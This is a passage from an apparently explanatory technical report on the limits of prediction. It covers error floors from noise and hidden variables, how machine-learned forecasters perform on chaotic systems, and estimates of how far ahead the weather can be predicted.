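Both calculations required the equations of the system. For some signals, a forecaster can find the floor without them. A signal's power spectrum S(ω) describes how its variance is spread over frequencies ω, from slow drifts to reading-to-reading jitter. If the signal is Gaussian (any set of its values jointly follows a bell curve) and stationary (its statistics do not change over time), the lowest one-step prediction variance is

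σ² = exp[ (1/2π) ∫ ln S(ω) dω ],

with the integral running from −π to π. This is the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. *Feedback Capacity of Stationary Gaussian Channels* attributes the underlying theorem to Gábor Szegő, Andrey Kolmogorov and Mark Krein. The entropy rate follows as ½ ln(2πeσ²), as *Predictive Information Rate in Discrete-time Gaussian Processes* (2012) sets out.

The formula is the geometric mean of the spectrum, while the signal's total variance is the ordinary mean. If the spectrum is flat, the two means are equal, so past readings don't help predict the next one. The more uneven the spectrum, the further the geometric mean falls below the ordinary one, and the more predictable the signal. For the system x′ = 0.9x + w, the spectrum of the readings falls from 19.25 at the lowest frequency to 0.30 at the highest. Its ordinary mean is 1.25 and its geometric mean is 0.55, the same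 floor the Kalman filter gave.

The spectrum determines the lowest achievable prediction error, but it doesn't always show how much of that error comes from the sensor and how much from the quantity being measured. If some of the apparent sensor noise were actually rapid jitter in the quantity itself, the record would have the same spectrum and the same error floor, but a better sensor would lower that floor by less. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as simultaneous readings of the same quantity from two sensors.

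Independent sensor noise adds a constant to the spectrum at every frequency. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this to show that longer histories lower the prediction variance only to a positive limit. Even very small noise can have a large effect. Suppose a signal with variance 1 has a spectrum of 2 in the lower half of the frequency range and zero in the upper half. The geometric mean of the spectrum is then zero, so an infinite noise-free record would allow perfect prediction of the next value. Sensor noise with a variance of 0.01 raises the minimum prediction variance to √(2.01 × 0.01), or about 0.14. Reducing the noise variance another hundredfold lowers that minimum only tenfold, to about 0.014.

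For non-Gaussian signals, the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula gives only the error of the best linear predictor. *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) extends it to a lower bound that holds for any prediction algorithm and falls as the signal becomes less Gaussian. In an extreme case, the logistic map at r = 4, values are uncorrelated at every lag, so the spectrum is flat and the formula gives a minimum error equal to the full variance of 0.125. However, anyone who knows the map's rule can compute the next value exactly from the present one.

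### Noise bits in images

Sensor noise in a digital image sets a minimum on the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel exactly. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ grey levels, its entropy is about log₂ σ + 2.05 bits, as long as σ is not much smaller than one level. For σ = 4, the entropy is 4.05 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits per pixel of an uncompressed greyscale image. Giving a model the true brightness of every point in the scene would not lower this minimum, because the brightness determines only the centre of the bell curve. Earlier frames of a video would not lower it either if the noise is independent from frame to frame.

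In *Computing the entropy rate of a quantized stationary Gaussian process*, Magland (2026) tested ten lossless compression methods on simulated noise with this standard deviation. The best method used 4.10 bits per sample, and the common program zlib used 5.48.

Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, compressed a large sample of telescope images and found that the compressed size depended almost entirely on the noise in the background sky. Stars and faint galaxies made little difference because they covered so few pixels, except in a couple of images of a dense star cluster. Their formula for the number of noise bits is log₂ σ + 1.79, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ = 4 gives 3.79 bits. This is the entropy of noise spread evenly over a range, which is about a quarter of a bit lower than the entropy of bell-curve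 noise with the same standard deviation.

These figures apply when the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours. Smoothing an image mixes noise between nearby pixels, which makes some of it predictable. In one of Magland's tests, filtering out the higher frequencies of the noise and rescaling the result to the original standard deviation lowered the entropy rate from 4.05 bits to 2.19. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels into one, without rescaling, would cut the noise's standard deviation from 4 levels to 1 and its entropy to about 2.1 bits per remaining pixel.

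A better camera can remove only some of the noise in an image. *A Lossy Method for Compressing Raw CCD Images* divides the noise of an ideal detector into read noise, which the electronics add, and photon noise, which comes from the random arrival of light. Better electronics reduce only the read noise. Photon noise grows with the square root of the number of photons detected, according to the *Fpack and Funpack User's Guide* (2011), the manual for a pair of image-compression programs. If a longer exposure raises a pixel's count from 100 photons to 10,000, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100, and the measurement becomes ten times more precise relative to its brightness. But if the camera records every photon, the noise takes 8.7 bits per pixel to encode instead of 5.4, so log loss is higher for the longer exposure.

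### Long histories in place of hidden variables

The record of a system often leaves out variables that affect what happens next. Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot moving along a line, with a sensor that measures its position every half second but not its speed. In their calculation, the variance of the speed estimate falls from 1 to 0.82 after one position reading and to 0.24 after two, because the distance between two positions indicates how fast the robot moved.

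Takens' theorem, proved by Floris Takens in 1981, extends this idea to nonlinear systems, including chaotic ones. If a deterministic system's long-run states fill a smooth set of dimension d, then 2d + 1 consecutive noise-free readings of almost any single quantity determine the full state. Those readings therefore also determine the next one, so the hidden variables no longer contribute to the floor. Later versions cover irregular sets like the one traced by the Lorenz system. That set has dimension about 2.06, so five readings of one variable are typically enough.

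If an instrument records only X in the Lorenz equations, one can calculate the hidden variables Y and Z by hand from how X changes over time. The first equation rearranges to Y = X + X′/10, where a prime denotes a rate of change. The second then gives Z = 28 − (Y + Y′)/X whenever X is not zero.

The theorem holds for almost any quantity, but it fails for some. Reversing the signs of X and Y together leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged, so every state has a mirror image with the same history of Z. A record of Z alone is not enough to tell which of the two states the system is in, although it can still be used to predict Z.

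Noise weakens this method because recovering hidden variables usually means subtracting nearly equal readings. Suppose the readings of X are 0.01 time units apart and each has an error of about 0.01, which is tiny compared with the normal swings of X. An estimate of Y from three neighbouring readings then has an error of about 0.07. Estimating Z requires the rate at which X′ changes, and the error in Z is about 3 near the steady states. A longer record lets a forecaster average out some of the noise, but in directions where errors grow, old readings become less useful, as they did for x′ = 2x.

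When a linear system's equations are known exactly but its readings are noisy, the forecast eventually remains uncertain in at most as many directions as the system has zero or positive Lyapunov exponents. *Rank deficiency of Kalman error covariance matrices in linear time-varying system* (Karthik S. and Jones, 2015) proves this limit. *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet and Karthik S., 2016) proves that the uncertainty shrinks onto the directions associated with those exponents, whatever the initial uncertainty was. The Lorenz system has exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.6, so if small errors in it behave as they do in a linear system, a long noisy record leaves at most two of its three directions uncertain.

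The theorem also doesn't provide a way to learn the rule that connects past readings to the next one. A model could search its training data for past moments that resemble the present, but in a system of dimension 20, matching the state to within a tenth of its range in every direction would take on the order of 10²⁰ examples. Any loss from having too few examples is reducible, though in practice it may never go away.

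### Memory and apparent noise

When a record leaves out a variable, the remaining variables follow different equations. Take a deterministic pair in which z is hidden:

next x = 0.5x + 0.2z

next z = 0.3x + 0.8z

Substituting the second equation into the first over and over removes z from everything except its starting value, z₀. Writing xₜ for the value of x after t steps,

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.06(xₜ₋₁ + 0.8xₜ₋₂ + 0.64xₜ₋₃ + …) + 0.2 × 0.8ᵗ z₀.

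In the full system, the next x depended only on the present x and z. Without z, it depends on the whole history of x, because earlier values of x influenced z and their effect persists in it. The last term comes from the unrecorded starting value of z, so it looks like noise to someone who observes only x. Here it shrinks by a fifth at each step and is almost gone after twenty steps. By then, the history of x can replace z in predicting the next x.

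The physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed a general way to rewrite the exact equations of a large physical system using only a chosen set of variables. In the new equations, the omitted variables appear as a term that depends on the chosen variables' past values and a fluctuating force that looks random. Similarly, when weather data leave out small eddies, the remaining variables depend on their own past values and are subject to fluctuations that look random.

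Hidden variables can produce apparent noise that never fades. A grain of pollen in water, for example, is pushed around by an enormous number of molecules. If a model leaves out the molecules, their effect appears as a drag that depends on the grain's past motion, plus a persistent random-looking force. For a deterministic system, Takens' theorem implies that a long enough noise-free record would usually make this force predictable. But the number of readings needed grows with the number of hidden variables, so for the pollen grain it would be astronomically large. Any noise in the readings would also obscure the tiny effects of individual molecules.

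How much a longer history helps also depends on how quickly the hidden variables change. Soil moisture changes slowly, so the past few weeks of air temperature can partly replace the missing moisture sensor. A gust of wind that pushes a boat between two speed readings may leave no trace in the earlier ones. To a forecaster who sees only the boat's speed, each gust acts like the random kick w in x′ = 0.9x + w. A longer speed record would not lower that part of the floor, but a wind gauge that detected gusts before they reached the boat would.

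## Experiments on chaotic systems with known equations

In a simulated chaotic system, researchers know the equations, the Lyapunov exponent λ and the error in the starting state. They can therefore calculate how far ahead the true equations could forecast and compare a trained model with that limit. They usually measure forecast length in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For the Lorenz system it is 1.1 time units, or about one and a half loops around a lobe of its attractor.

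Measured in Lyapunov times, the forecast horizon for a starting error δ is ln(Δ/δ), where Δ is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. A common choice for Δ is half the system's standard deviation. Rounding a number to 64 bits, the usual precision in scientific computing, changes it by up to about 10⁻¹⁶ of its size, which limits the forecast to about 36 Lyapunov times. Rounding to 32 bits limits it to about 16.

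### Reaching the limit set by initial precision

For many years, no learned model came near 36 Lyapunov times. Reservoir computing was one of the more successful approaches. It feeds the data through a large network with fixed random connections and fits only the output layer, with a single linear regression. *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data* (Pathak, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) used it to forecast solutions of a chaotic equation for flame fronts from past data alone. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) surveyed published results for the Lorenz system and reported that reservoir computers predicted it for 3 to 13 Lyapunov times. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, an older type of neural network for sequences, reached at most 6.

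Their own method, PolyProp, is polynomial regression:

1. For each recorded state (X, Y, Z), compute every product of powers of the three variables, such as X²YZ, up to some total degree. Degree 16 gives 969 terms.
2. Find the weighted sums of these terms that best match the next recorded state.
3. Apply the fitted rule to the last known state, then to its own output, and so on.

The regression runs in 512-bit arithmetic, because many of the terms are so nearly redundant that ordinary rounding errors would spoil the fit.

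| Precision of the data | ln(Δ/δ) | Horizon of the true equations | Horizon of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 15.9 | 15.7 | about 15.7 |
| 64-bit | 36.0 | 34.7 | 35.7 |

The learned rule therefore reaches the limit set by initial precision. Its small lead in the last row disappeared when Schötz and Boers generated the data with a more accurate solver, which gave 35.6 for the learned rule and 35.8 for the equations. The rule also needs little data. In one run, 1,024 readings covering 14.5 Lyapunov times were enough to forecast the next 32 Lyapunov times. When the data had 512-bit precision, the horizon rose to 105.

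The method works only for small systems, because the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. The largest system in the main tests had nine variables, and the method passed the test there by matching the true equations from 32-bit data.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar systems

PolyProp learns each system from scratch, whereas a pretrained time-series model learns from a large collection of other records. The pretrained model is then given a short stretch of readings from a new system, called the context, and predicts how it continues without further training. *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) tested one such model, Chronos, on 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables each. Chronos converts each reading into one of a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next symbol, as a language model does with text. Its training data included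 about 10¹¹ readings, none from simulated chaotic systems.

Zhang and Gilpin took 20 trajectories with different starting points from each system. They gave Chronos 512 readings of one variable, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and had it predict the next 300, covering 10 Lyapunov times. They also trained five other kinds of model separately on the same 512 readings, tuning them for each system.

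Forecasts from the larger versions of Chronos stayed accurate for a median of about one Lyapunov time. These versions beat all the custom-trained models except NBEATS, a neural network designed for forecasting. Of the five versions, which range from 8 million to 710 million parameters, the three largest did about equally well, and better than the two smallest. Results also varied widely with the starting point. One forecast of the Lorenz system stayed accurate for more than three Lyapunov times, while another, which started in a different part of the system, failed much sooner.

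The limit on prediction depends on the starting error as well as the Lyapunov time, although Zhang and Gilpin describe one Lyapunov time as beyond the expected degree of predictability. Inverting the horizon formula gives the starting error at which the true equations would have the same horizon as each model.

| Forecaster | Horizon (Lyapunov times) | Equivalent starting error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, typical of the 135 systems | 1 | 0.37 Δ |
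| Best LSTM network, Lorenz system | 6 | 0.0025 Δ |
| Best reservoir computer, Lorenz system | 13 | 0.000002 Δ |
| PolyProp, Lorenz system | 35.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ Δ |

The comparison is rough because the studies define Δ differently and Chronos received far less data. The custom-trained models did better when they received all the variables, so part of the error comes from using only one. Even so, Chronos is only about as accurate as a forecast that uses the correct equations but starts from a state that is off by more than a third of the error that would make the forecast useless. Since Chronos's input was free of noise, most of its error at short lead times is reducible.

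After its point forecasts failed, Chronos still produced trajectories with roughly the right shape and statistics. Zhang and Gilpin checked this by comparing the fractal dimension of each system's attractor, the set of states the system settles onto, with that of the predicted attractor. Larger models again did better, and a small custom-trained transformer with poor point forecasts captured the shape about as well as Chronos.

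### Context parroting

Much of this success arises because Chronos often finds an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the most recent readings and copies what came next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this strategy into an algorithm that needs no training. It finds the closest earlier match to the last few readings and copies the readings that followed. If the copying reaches the end of the context, the copied readings repeat.

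On the same 135 systems, with contexts of 512 readings, the algorithm beat Chronos and five other pretrained models in both point forecasts and attractor statistics. It used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

Copying works because the copied stretch is a real trajectory of the same system, starting from a slightly different state. If the best match is a distance ℓ from the present state, the error starts at ℓ and grows at the system's Lyapunov exponent, giving a horizon of ln(Δ/ℓ). Longer contexts contain closer matches, and on an attractor of dimension d, the typical distance to the best match shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the context length. Zhang and Gilpin derive this scaling and find that the measured rates of improvement broadly agree with it, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across systems.

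A context ten times as long therefore adds (ln 10)/d Lyapunov times to the horizon, or 1.1 for the Lorenz system, where d is about 2.06. Extending the horizon from 5 to 36 Lyapunov times by copying would require about 10²⁸ times as much data, whereas PolyProp reached 36 with a few thousand readings. PolyProp needs far less data because it learns the rule, and a rule fitted to one part of the attractor can correct the forecast for the small gap between the present state and its nearest match.

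A model can also match a system's long-run statistics by copying its context, because the system produced that context and any long enough piece of it has roughly the right statistics. Good long-run statistics are therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model unable to beat parroting has arguably "failed to learn the underlying physics". Chronos did beat parroting when the context was short, perhaps by continuing local trends, so it doesn't rely on copying alone.

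In an earlier experiment, Zhang and Gilpin cut the context into short pieces and shuffled them, leaving only the last piece in place. Chronos forecast better from a long shuffled context than from the last piece alone. It can therefore use information about which values and short patterns are common, even when they are out of order.

Instead of copying, other pretrained models produce forecasts that flatten towards the average. *Context parroting* treats this as a failure, but it is also what their training rewards. TimesFM and Time-MoE, two of the models compared, are trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the long-run average once a model can no longer predict the system's state. Chronos is trained on log loss, which instead favours forecasting the full range of likely values. The flattening does show that these models stop predicting the state early, since the true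 equations would still give accurate forecasts at that point.

### Training on many chaotic systems

Later models train on chaotic systems directly. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 known systems and generated about 20,000 new ones. To make each new system, they randomly changed the parameters of two systems and made one drive the other, keeping only the combinations that passed tests for chaos. They tested their model, also called Panda, on about 9,300 systems derived from 20 of the originals, and no system derived from those 20 appeared in training. Unlike Chronos, Panda processes all the recorded variables together. It beat Chronos at short-term forecasting, even after they trained Chronos further on Panda's training data.

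One experiment used eight training sets with the same total number of readings to measure the value of including more systems. The sets ranged from about 156 systems with 128 starting points each to about 20,000 systems with one starting point each. Error on systems outside the training set fell steadily as the number of training systems rose. More trajectories from a system already in the set add detail about that system but little information about how others behave.

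The evidence on model size is less clear. Over 128 forecast steps, the median percentage error was 26.2 for a version with 42 million parameters and 20.6 for one with 72 million. But the larger version also trained for twice as many steps, on data with more starting points and a wider range of timescales, so its size may account for only part of the gain. Both errors are far above the irreducible error, which should be close to zero over such a short forecast because the test data contain no measurement noise.

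Panda's long forecasts eventually flatten. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a model designed to avoid this. It blends the outputs of several small recurrent networks, weighting each according to the context. DynaMix has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems. On 54 unfamiliar systems, with contexts of 2,000 readings, it reproduced long-run statistics better than Chronos, Panda and the other pretrained models, and it matched the best of them at forecasting ten steps ahead. Variety in the training data still matters, but a suitable design can achieve a lot with few systems.

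Hemmer and Durstewitz also checked whether small errors grow at the right rate in the model's forecasts. For the Lorenz system, they estimated a Lyapunov exponent of 0.87 from the true trajectory, 0.96 from DynaMix's forecast and 0.02 from Chronos's. A repeating copy would be expected to give a value near zero. Zhang and Gilpin point out that the test is less decisive with a longer context, because a long copied stretch of a chaotic trajectory will also give a positive estimate. Their parroting algorithm also beat DynaMix on the 135 systems, though with the shorter context of 512 readings.

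A harder test is to predict something that the context does not contain. DynaMix passed a simple version of this test by correctly predicting a two-variable system from starting points outside the range of the context. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a model of a food chain that can collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, both when the system was safe and when it was heading for collapse, but could not reliably predict whether the system would collapse.

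### Limited computing power

The limit of 36 Lyapunov times assumes that the forecaster can carry out the necessary calculation. Finzi and colleagues, whose cellular-automaton experiment showed a loss stuck above an irreducible loss of zero, define a separate floor for forecasters with limited computing time. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

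length of the program in bits + average log loss on the data.

The second term, for the chosen program, is the time-bounded entropy of the data. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The chosen program is one of the possible predictors, so its loss cannot be below the irreducible loss, but it can be far above it. Counting the program's length separates structure from apparent randomness, because the chosen program includes a pattern only if the pattern saves more bits of loss than it takes to write down.

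For a million fair coin flips, the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. A strictly alternating string of zeros and ones has almost none of either. If a secure pseudorandom generator produces a million bits from a random 256-bit seed, the true entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any forecaster whose computing time grows no faster than a power of the seed's length, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

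Under this report's definition, the gap between time-bounded entropy and true entropy is reducible loss, although perhaps no practical learner can remove it. A floor fitted to the losses of neural networks may therefore be closer to the time-bounded entropy than to the irreducible loss.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. In the simpler method, the final loss gives the time-bounded entropy, and the area between the loss curve and that final level gives the epiplexity. If a network's loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per reading to 5 over the first 100,000 readings and then stays there, the area is ½ × 3 × 100,000, so the network has learned about 150,000 bits of structure. It still cannot predict the remaining 5 bits per reading. Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic and also give a more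 rigorous one, which trains a second network on data generated by the first.

Their chaotic example is the Lorenz system. Someone with unlimited computing power and the exact starting state could replay the simulation, so its later states would hold no new information. A forecaster with less computing power loses track of the state, so later positions look random. But that forecaster can still learn the long-run distribution, which the three equations don't state explicitly, so running the simulation also creates structure worth learning.

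The Lorenz system is much easier to predict than a pseudorandom generator. Each additional Lyapunov time requires about 0.43 more decimal digits of precision, so the computation needed rises gradually as the forecast gets longer. 512-bit arithmetic is enough for about 355 Lyapunov times. For this system, the computational limits on prediction come mainly from low-precision arithmetic and from how much a network learns. Schötz and Boers found that even the true equations, run in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, stay close to a 64-bit run for only about 12 Lyapunov times.

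### From simulations to sensors

Most instruments are far less precise than any of these simulations. If a sensor's error is 1% of the signal's standard deviation, a forecast that runs the true equations from one reading has a horizon of ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9 Lyapunov times. If the error is 0.1%, the horizon is 6.2. With such sensors, a method that reached 13 Lyapunov times on clean data and one that reached 36 could perform equally well, because their longer horizons depended on digits that the sensors do not provide. Schötz and Boers note that measurements good to 15 digits exist only in specialised fields such as atomic clocks.

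With noisy data, their learned rule still matched the true equations when both started from the same noisy state. A forecaster could do better by also using earlier readings, as a Kalman filter does, but benchmarks with noise-free data don't measure this skill. Suppose readings of the full Lorenz state arrive every 0.03 time units with independent noise, and errors grow steadily at the average rate. Combining all past readings would cut the starting error to about a quarter of a single reading's error, which would extend the useful forecast by about 1.4 Lyapunov times.

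A model can also score well on simulated data by learning the simulator. When Schötz and Boers recorded the Lorenz system at every step of their solver, the prediction horizon jumped to more than 322 Lyapunov times. One solver step is exactly a polynomial of degree 8, so the regression could recover the solver's formula, which has no equivalent in a real fluid.

Real systems also change while sensors record them. Chronos's forecasts became steadily worse as Zhang and Gilpin made their simulated systems drift. Hemmer and Durstewitz list changing statistics, tipping points and widely different timescales among the cases where DynaMix fails.

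Some of these studies also include real recordings. Panda beat the retrained Chronos on a double pendulum, crawling worms and a network of electronic circuits. On the circuit recordings, parroting had a mean absolute error of 0.083 over 50 steps, against 0.111 for Chronos, the next best. On heart recordings, parroting had the lowest absolute error, while a pretrained model called Moirai had the lowest squared error. These comparisons show which forecaster is better, but measuring how much of the remaining error is reducible would require the exact equations and the noise-free state.

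## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Nobody knows the atmosphere's exact equations or state, so meteorologists cannot calculate its forecast horizon as they can for the Lorenz system. They estimate it with twin experiments, in which they run a weather model twice from slightly different states. The first run stands in for the real weather, and the second for a forecast that has the right equations but a small starting error.

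The difference grows until the two runs are no more alike than two random days from the same season. The mean squared difference then levels off at twice the natural variance of the weather, because the two states are unrelated and each contributes its own variance. The time this takes is the limit of predictability for that model and starting error.

### Where the two-week figure came from

In 1966, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported a study of whether a worldwide observing programme was feasible. Using twin experiments with early global models, they put the limit of weather prediction at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer", as Shen, Pielke and colleagues recount in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024).

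The two-week estimate relied mainly on a model by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, in which small errors doubled in about five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate therefore implies a starting error about a seventh as large as the error of a useless forecast. A smaller starting error would have given a longer limit.

Errors grew at different rates in other models of the time. In Joseph Smagorinsky's, the simulated weather was nearly periodic for the first 30 days and errors grew slowly. Once the weather became less regular, errors doubled in six or seven days. Smagorinsky later put the limit at three weeks or more. In the 1980s, Lorenz found that errors doubled in about 3.5 days in more realistic models, according to UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere. At that rate, errors grow sevenfold in about ten days. Shen and colleagues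 conclude that the two-week limit was a reasonable extrapolation from early models and not a law of physics.

### Practical and intrinsic limits

The practical horizon is how far ahead the weather can be predicted with current observations and models, so improving them extends it. The intrinsic horizon is how far ahead it could be predicted with a nearly perfect model and a nearly perfect starting state. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) estimates both for the mid-latitudes, the regions between the tropics and the poles.

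The researchers used the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran ensembles of ten forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, with slightly different starting states. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and in the other by a tenth of that. The forecasts in the first set took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as unrelated weather, and those in the second took 14 to 15 days.

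Fifteen days ahead, one of the runs with a tiny starting error predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the contiguous United States. In reality, northern Europe had a severe cold spell and temperatures in most of the United States were close to normal. The unperturbed forecast also missed the European cold, but its weather maps differed from the perturbed run's about as much as they differed from reality.

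Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's starting error by 20% would gain about one day, and halving it would gain two. If every halving gained two days, a tenfold cut would gain 6.6, but in their simulations it gained only three to five. They describe the slowdown with an equation for ε, the error variance as a share of its final level:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The constant β adds error even when ε is zero. It represents errors that begin at small scales, such as in thunderstorms, and spread to larger ones. The factor 1 − ε stops the growth once the forecast has lost all its skill.

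The table shows how long ε takes to reach 0.95 when α is 0.6 per day. These are illustrative values that roughly reproduce the simulations.

| Starting ε | Horizon if β = 0 (days) | Horizon if β = 0.002 per day (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.0002 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.000002 | 26.8 | 14.4 |

Without β, each tenfold cut in the error (a hundredfold cut in its variance) adds the same 7.7 days to the horizon. Including β limits the horizon to 14.4 days, however good the observations. The case for a strict limit near two weeks therefore depends on β, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by fitting the curve to their simulations.

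The simulations suggest a physical source for the limit on prediction. Differences between runs first appeared where it was raining, then spread with the surrounding storm system, and after three days covered the mid-latitudes. Small features became unpredictable first. Those smaller than 200 km could be predicted for less than three days, those below 400 km for less than five and those below 1,000 km for less than ten.

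Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, used a model with cells about 4 km apart, fine enough to simulate most large thunderstorms directly. The starting error was random temperature noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, far below any observational error. During the first two days, errors grew mainly through thunderstorms and similar processes, much as in Lorenz's k^(−5/3) flow, which has a finite predictability limit. From day 2 to day 13, they grew with the large storm systems, as in a k^(−3) flow, which has no such limit. Judt estimated a global limit of two to three weeks, based on three pairs of runs.

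*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that in Judt's experiments and similar ones, errors level off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. But a long intrinsic horizon doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Scales of predictability at different latitudes* calls for different forecasting methods in the tropics because short-term predictability is poor there in practice.

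Twin experiments measure the predictability of a model, which may differ from that of the atmosphere. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected to the 2018 study because of model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that the objection does not apply to an intrinsic limit, which assumes a perfect model. The limit is defined that way, but any estimate of it still has to come from an imperfect model. A better defence is that Zhang and colleagues also ran a pair of forecasts with a different, 3-kilometre model, and the errors grew in much the same way.

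### Forecast skill in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters usually score large-scale weather maps by anomaly correlation. They subtract the seasonal average at each point on the map from both the forecast and the actual weather, then correlate the two sets of differences. The usual variable is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level.

By convention, a forecast is useful until the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from the seasonal average drops to 0.6. If the forecast departures are as large as the observed ones, a correlation of r gives a mean squared error of 2(1 − r) times the natural variance. The error is 0.8 times the natural variance at a correlation of 0.6. At 0.5 it equals the natural variance, which is the same error as always forecasting the seasonal average.

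By this measure, Zhang and colleagues put ECMWF's practical horizon at around 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Since then, models that learn from past weather have overtaken the physics model. ECMWF began using its learned model, AIFS, in February 2025. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that learned models could predict large-scale weather about a third of a day further ahead than the physics model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically has 5–15% less error than the physics model several days ahead. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but tends to underestimate their strength.

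Ensembles, which give a range of possible outcomes, have improved more clearly than single physics-based forecasts. ECMWF reported that in 2024 its ensemble's skill score for temperatures over Europe stayed above 25% for forecasts more than ten days ahead for the first time. An upgrade that November brought the largest improvement in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Haiden and colleagues found no clear recent gain in how long a single physics-based forecast keeps a correlation above 0.8. The practical horizon for single forecasts therefore probably remains much closer to 10 days than to the 15 in the twin experiments.

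The horizon also depends on the type of forecast. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensembles keep some skill for up to about 23 days. Well beyond the range at which any single forecast of the daily weather is useful, an ensemble can still show that a cold week is slightly more likely than usual.

### Fitting the starting state to the outcome

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by searching for starting states from which a model would follow the weather that occurred. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. It was trained on ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Their version has a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator, and its training data ended in 2015.

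For each start date in 2020, they left GraphCast unchanged and adjusted its input:

1. Start from the ERA5 record of the atmosphere and forecast two days ahead.
2. Compare every six-hour step with the weather that ERA5 shows for that time.
3. Trace the error back through the network to find how each number in the starting state affected it.
4. Adjust the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
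5. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the adjusted state.

They did this for 732 starts, two a day throughout the year, and fitted each one to the following 14 days. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts. The reduction was at least 77% for every start. For 61 of the starts, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the following 32 days. The anomaly correlation for 500-hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically distinguishable from that of the control forecasts until day 33.

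The adjusted forecasts might have had smaller errors only because they were smoother. For example, a forecast with realistic departures and a correlation of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.8 times the natural variance. Shrinking all its departures to 60% of their size reduces the error to 0.64 without adding any information. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim separated out the "information error", which measures how much of the real pattern the forecast misses. In the example, shrinking the departures raises this error from 0.40 to 0.64 of their natural size. Smoothing doesn't explain the result, because the information error of the adjusted forecasts fell substantially while their departures stayed close to their real size for most variables.

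They also repeated the procedure for 12 starts, taking both the starting states and the outcomes from MERRA-2, a separate reconstruction of past weather. The errors fell by as much or slightly more, so the improvement probably did not depend on scoring GraphCast against the reconstruction it had learned from. But the repeat still used GraphCast and a known outcome, so it cannot show whether the adjustments corrected the starting state or compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

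### Corrections to the weather or to the model

If the adjustments mainly corrected mistakes in ERA5, they should help other models too. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei with a different design, from the 732 adjusted states. Pangu-Weather benefited most at four days, when its error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, so the larger sample weakened the evidence that the adjustments help other models.

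The 21% may understate how much of the adjustment was a real correction. Pangu-Weather takes one starting state, whereas GraphCast takes two, six hours apart, so Pangu-Weather received only half the adjusted information. It also has no input for vertical air movement, and converting the states to its finer grid introduced errors. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly improve the estimate of the weather and partly compensate for GraphCast's errors, but they cannot yet determine how much of each.

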